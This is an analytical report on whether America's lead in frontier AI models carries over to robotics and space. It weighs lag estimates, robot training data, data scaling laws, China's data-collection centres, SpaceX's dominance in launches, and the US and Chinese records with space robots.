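American companies still had the strongest AI models in late 2026, but their lead was a matter of months. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote that the lag might be only three to six months. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could grow to nine months, partly because of export controls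 and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

Other analysts measure the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was around 3 per cent by October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But Stanford University's AI Index had put it at 2.7 per cent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). The analysts used different scales, so combining their figures into one series would wrongly suggest that the gap more than tripled between April and May.

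Percentage gaps also shrink as a test becomes too easy. Suppose the best American model scores 60 out of 100 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 50, a gap of 17 per cent. A year later they score 96 and 93, a gap of only 3 per cent. Yet the Chinese model has gone from making 1.25 times as many errors as the American one to making 1.75 times as many. Measuring the gap as a lag in months avoids this problem, although the lag depends on how often companies release models.

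China's position looks better if an assessor counts strong developers instead of comparing the countries' best models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

Robot makers care about the best model they can get. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A robot maker in Shenzhen or Stuttgart that downloads the best open model is therefore only about four months behind a company with access to the best closed one, a short delay compared with the years it takes to develop a reliable robot.

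### How an AI lead reaches robots

Better AI can improve robots. In VerWey's account, language models break instructions into steps, and models that handle images as well as text recognise objects and work out how to use them. Developers also need chips to train these models, simulate a robot's surroundings and run the models on the robot.

General-purpose AI can also control robots directly, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did in RoboColosseum. In December 2025, NASA engineers used Claude to plan two drives, totalling about 450 metres, for the Mars rover Perseverance. The engineers checked the plans in simulation before sending them, so Claude helped plan the routes rather than controlling the rover live.

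AI can also help countries that are behind. Matthew Malchano of Boston Dynamics testified at the same hearing as Fenkell that engineers can now build and program in 30 months what took his company 30 years. His company competes with cheaper Chinese robots and wants federal support. If he is even roughly right, American progress in AI has made an American company's long experience less valuable.

The simplest test of whether a lead in AI brings a lead in robotics is the record since 2023. American companies have produced every frontier model since then, but sold less than 5 per cent of the world's humanoids in 2025. The AI lead may still help American companies sell robots later, but after three years it has not produced a lead in sales. Caixin Global, citing the AI Index, reports that robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real-world tasks, although the best models had passed human baselines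 in science and coding.

Hardware also limits robots. VerWey points out that batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software. A robot with a better AI model still needs durable hands. Musk told Tesla's shareholders on 4 December 2026 that mass-producing Optimus was at least ten times as hard as designing a prototype, and perhaps a hundred times as hard for some parts. 凤凰网科技 reported that he expected useful robots that Tesla could make at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla can use some of the best AI in the world, so its delays are good evidence that AI is not the only bottleneck. Musk also said that every company he knew of that could compete with Tesla on manufacturing scale was Chinese.

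Data for training robots are also scarce. Language models learn from text that people had already put on the web, whereas someone has to produce most robot data deliberately. In November 2025 the American start-up Generalist AI announced that it had collected 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, far more than any public dataset. YouTube's users would upload that much video in about nine hours at 500 hours a minute, the rate the company used to report.

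So far, a lead in chips has mattered less for robot models than for language models. OpenVLA, an open robot model released in 2024 by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, took 14 days to train on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. That is about 21,500 chip-hours, or roughly $43,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The researchers kept costs down by starting from an open language model that Meta had already trained at far greater expense. Larger robot models cost much more, but a company in any country can also start from an open language model.

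According to VerWey, the American companies Nvidia and Meta release open models for robotics partly because they hope developers will adopt the rest of their software. A Chinese company can use such a model in a Chinese-made robot, and the IFR notes that a humanoid and its AI don't necessarily come from the same company. The AI then counts as American in a comparison of models, while the robot's sale counts as Chinese.

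An American lead in AI would therefore carry over to robots if the best models stayed closed, if they were clearly better than open models at physical tasks, and if American companies could build enough reliable robot hardware. The best closed models may already be clearly better at physical tasks, but American companies cannot yet build enough reliable hardware.

### Do working robots produce useful data?

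The argument from robots to AI rests on Cheung's loop, from deployment to data to better models and back to deployment.

Most robots working today contribute almost nothing to this process. An arm that welds one car body a minute for 6,000 hours a year repeats the same movements 360,000 times. Because factory arms have few sensors, even a complete record of this work would contain little about objects, people or mistakes. Humanoids can record much more, but there are far fewer of them, and data from a robot dancing at a theme park is of little use for teaching robots to pick things up.

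Developers also have to get the data. A car company may not let a supplier film its assembly line, and rival robot makers have little reason to share what they record. Data from China's humanoids are probably scattered among many makers, so an American company with a tenth as many humanoids as all of China could have more usable data than any single Chinese maker.

Data from one kind of robot can help another, within limits. In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), researchers from 21 institutions pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. A model trained on the combined data succeeded about 50 per cent more often, on average, than the models individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. The gain was largest for laboratories with little data. Most of the robots were arms with simple grippers. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first stage of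 training π0.5 came from mobile robots doing household tasks, yet the model could tidy kitchens that were not in its training data.

Moving a model to a humanoid is harder. π0.5 did very well on RoboColosseum's two-armed robot but failed every task on the humanoid. The tasks also differed, but it would still be unsafe to assume that training on data from millions of arms will enable a humanoid to fold towels.

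### How performance grows with data

More data do improve robot models, but variety matters more than quantity. Fanqi Lin and colleagues, in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. They changed the number of places, the number of objects and the number of demonstrations separately. Performance in unfamiliar settings followed a power law, which for failures has the form

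failure rate = c × n^(−α)

where n is the number of different places or objects in the training data, and c and α are constants that depend on the task. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping.

Under a power law, each equal reduction in failures requires more additional places than the last. If α were 0.3, doubling the number of places would cut failures by 19 per cent, from 20 in every hundred attempts to about 16. Halving failures would take about ten times as many places. A hundred robots in a hundred different shops could therefore provide more useful training data than ten thousand on identical production lines.

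The study also weakens the case for linking deployment to data. Lin and colleagues collected data with hand-held grippers that people carried from place to place, so they didn't need working robots to gather it. In one afternoon, four people gathered enough data for a robot to succeed at two fairly simple tasks about 90 per cent of the time in new places. Generalist AI likewise placed devices and robots in homes and workplaces to collect data, rather than waiting for customers to buy robots.

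The best evidence that robots can improve on the job comes from Physical Intelligence. In November 2025 the company let robots practise tasks such as making coffee and folding boxes, with people correcting some of their mistakes, and then retrained the model on the results. On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company ran the experiment itself, and the experiment needed close supervision, which an ordinary customer may not provide. But it shows that a robot's mistakes are useful data if someone records and labels them.

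### What Chinese data centres have produced

In China too, companies and local governments run centres just to record training data instead of waiting for customers. Cheung describes a Beijing base with more than 120 robots in over 30 settings, from factory work to elderly care.

The best-documented result is AgiBot World, a dataset that AgiBot began to release at the end of 2024. It contains about a million recordings from roughly 100 robots, covering 217 tasks and nearly 3,000 hours. AgiBot and its research partners reported that models trained on it performed 30 per cent better on average than models trained on Open X-Embodiment. A humanoid centre in Beijing helped produce RoboMIND, a dataset of 107,000 recordings from four kinds of robot. Both datasets are open, so American researchers can use them as easily as Chinese researchers can.

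These published datasets are small compared with what the centres could record. If the Beijing base ran 120 robots for 17 hours every day, it would log about 745,000 robot-hours a year, nearly three times Generalist AI's collection. The useful total would be much lower, because operators must reset the objects after each attempt and most of the recordings might show the same few rooms. An assessor should ask how many different places and objects each dataset covers before comparing datasets by hours.

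Fenkell estimates that China has about 90 per cent of the robot data that companies can buy, and produces it at 60 per cent lower cost than American companies. These figures are internal estimates from Scale AI, which competes with the Chinese sellers. They also leave out data that Tesla, Physical Intelligence, AgiBot and others keep for themselves, which may be the most valuable. If the estimate is correct, American robot makers can buy the same data as their Chinese rivals. Their problem would then be relying on a supplier that Beijing could cut off, or whose data someone could tamper with.

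Fenkell also estimates that China's government invests between $1 billion and $1.5 billion a year in AI data, ten to fifteen times as much as the US government. The estimate covers all of AI, so it doesn't show how much China spends on robots.

### Does the loop close?

Better models must also bring in more buyers. In the example with α at 0.3, a maker that doubles the number of places where its robots work reduces failures from 20 per cent to 16. For the loop to run unaided, that improvement would have to attract enough customers to double the number of places again. It might if a large group of buyers would accept a failure rate of 16 per cent but not 20. If factories need fewer than one failure in a hundred attempts, sales could stay flat through many rounds of improvement. Buyers also consider price, safety rules and how long the robots' hands last, and more data alone won't solve those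 problems.

China's deployment programme can keep the loop going for a while, because state-owned companies will buy robots before they are good enough for other customers. This is the strongest form of the argument for China, but it depends on the robots doing varied work, the companies recording it and developers being able to use the records. If officials count only deployed robots, the programme could meet its targets without improving any model.

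Driverless cars are a useful test because the loop has had years to work. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software, in millions of cars that can send data back to the company. Yet Waymo, with a tiny fraction of the cars, provided millions of driverless rides in 2025, when Tesla had barely begun offering them. The comparison shows that the company with the most machines on the road need not have the best autonomous system. It doesn't prove that Tesla's data were useless, because Waymo uses more sensors and detailed maps, and it started earlier.

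The wider claim, that losing in robotics means losing in AI, has even less support. China has installed more than half of the world's new factory robots every year since 2023, and in those years every frontier AI model was American. Developers have improved language models with text, code and practice on problems that a computer can check, none of which comes from robots. A3's warning could be correct if "the AI race" meant AI for machines in the physical world. It could also come true if future general models needed experience of that world, but the evidence so far gives no reason to expect this soon.

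### Space: one company decides the ranking

The United States is far ahead in launches and satellites, almost entirely because of SpaceX. The table gives approximate figures for 2025, the last complete year, and counts Rocket Lab's launches from New Zealand as American.

| Measure | United States | United States without SpaceX | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital launches | about 190 | fewer than 30 | just over 90 |
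| Mass put into orbit | over 1,900 tonnes | probably under 150 tonnes | probably under 460 tonnes |
| Active satellites at year-end | over 10,000 | roughly 1,000 to 2,000 | over 1,000 |

The mass figures are estimates. About 120 of SpaceX's 165 launches carried satellites for Starlink, its own internet service. At around 16 tonnes a launch, that comes to about 1,900 tonnes. The Chinese figure is based on an average of five tonnes a launch, which is probably too high.

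The American lead is about two to one in launches, at least four to one in mass and perhaps ten to one in satellites. In launch counts, a small rocket with one satellite is equal to a large one with 28, much as a cheap arm is equal to an expensive one in robot counts. Measuring mass corrects for this, but the result depends heavily on Starlink satellites, which SpaceX launches for itself. Satellite counts favour countries that build large networks of small satellites.

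Without SpaceX, China would be well ahead of the United States in launches and mass launched, and it is unclear which country would lead in satellites. A ranking that left SpaceX out would be unfair, since its rockets are American by any rule. But excluding it is a useful test of the wider claim, because a lead that rests on one company is poor evidence that a country's engineering is superior in general. Such a lead could also shrink quickly if the company ran into trouble or a rival matched it.

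China may come to rival SpaceX in reusable rockets. In a December bulletin, USCC (2025) reported a warning from General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, that China's investment in these rockets could lead to it "overtaking U.S. leadership". The commission had earlier cited experts who expected Chinese reusable rockets to be competitive with SpaceX's by 2030. Two such rockets, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit on their first flights in December 2025, but neither booster landed safely. SpaceX had first landed a booster ten years earlier. Repeated flights of the same Chinese booster would be much better evidence of progress than an increase in launches.

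### Robots in space

A claim about both robotics and space should also be tested against a comparison of space robots, because rockets are not robots in the relevant sense. The results below run to the end of 2025.

| Field | United States | China | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station arms | The main arm on the International Space Station is 17.6 metres long and Canadian | Tiangong's main arm is about 10 metres long and Chinese | China in making its own; the United States and its partners in experience |
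| Lunar rovers | No robotic rover had driven on the Moon | Two, including the first on the far side | China |
| Mars rovers | Five, two still working | One, which worked for about a year | United States, clearly |
| Robotic sample return | 122 grams from an asteroid, in 2023 | 3.7 kilograms from the Moon, in 2020 and 2024 | China for the Moon, the United States for asteroids |
| Satellite servicing | Two craft took over the steering of customers' satellites, from 2020 | One craft towed away a dead satellite in 2022 | Close; the United States in commercial use |

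The United States has the strongest record on Mars. By the end of 2025, its Perseverance rover had driven nearly 40 kilometres, with onboard software steering for about 90% of that distance. China's Zhurong rover covered less than two kilometres. Distance is a fairly good measure of useful work, though a rover that stops to drill may achieve more than one that keeps driving.

China leads in lunar robotics. Its Chang'e-5 and Chang'e-6 missions landed, drilled for samples, launched them from the surface and transferred them to another spacecraft in lunar orbit, all without astronauts. The American Apollo missions brought back about a hundred times as much rock between 1969 and 1972, but astronauts collected it, so it isn't evidence about robotics.

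Tianwen-2, the probe mentioned in Li's speech and CGTN's commentary, launched in May 2025 to collect samples from a near-Earth asteroid. Japan first returned asteroid samples in 2010, and the United States did so in 2023. China would join them if Tianwen-2 succeeds, but it would not be ahead. It could move ahead on Mars, where it plans to launch a sample-return mission around 2028. NASA's Perseverance rover has already collected samples there, but in January 2026 Congress declined to fund the agency's existing plan to bring them to Earth.

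Satellite servicing is the hardest field to compare because some of it is military. The American defence company Northrop Grumman built craft that attach to ageing satellites and steer them for paying customers, which is good evidence of demand. In 2025, outside observers watched two Chinese satellites, Shijian-21 and Shijian-25, come together in what looked like a refuelling test, but China has published little about it.

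### Factory robots do not predict space robots

China landed its first lunar rover in 2013, when it had about 133,000 factory robots, less than half of Japan's total. India landed a lunar rover in 2023 with roughly a sixth as many factory robots as Germany, which has never landed a rover on the Moon or Mars. South Korea has the highest robot density in the world but has not landed a rover on the Moon or Mars either. Canada, which is not among the largest users of factory robots, built the main robotic arm for the International Space Station.

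Building factory robots and building space robots require different strengths. A factory-robot maker succeeds by producing thousands of similar machines cheaply, and a technician can repair them. A space agency builds one or two, tests them for years, and then operates them from a great distance in cold and radiation. Governments pay for most space robotics, so the results depend heavily on what each government chose to fund. For example, the United States could have sent a robotic rover to the Moon decades ago but spent the money on Mars.

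China's industrial strategy also produced different results in robotics and space. USCC's *Made in China 2025* (2025) lists space equipment, but not robotics, among the technologies in which China met most of its targets. The strategy covered both. In Zhang's article, Burnstein attributed China's robotics lead to a shared national strategy, which is the best reason to expect success in both fields at once. The record suggests that such a strategy raises the chances of success in both, but that success in one field does not reliably predict success in the other.

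Shared suppliers provide a weaker connection. NASA's Mars rovers use harmonic reducers, and both fields also use motors, cameras and batteries. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) describes how China is building its humanoid industry on its existing manufacturing. That works because humanoids and electric cars need many of the same parts in large numbers. But a rover needs only a few dozen gearboxes, and its makers care far more about reliability than price.

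Factory automation is most likely to matter in satellite production, where companies build the same machine many times. But SpaceX launched roughly 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025 and built them all in the United States, which has less than a fifth as many factory robots as China.
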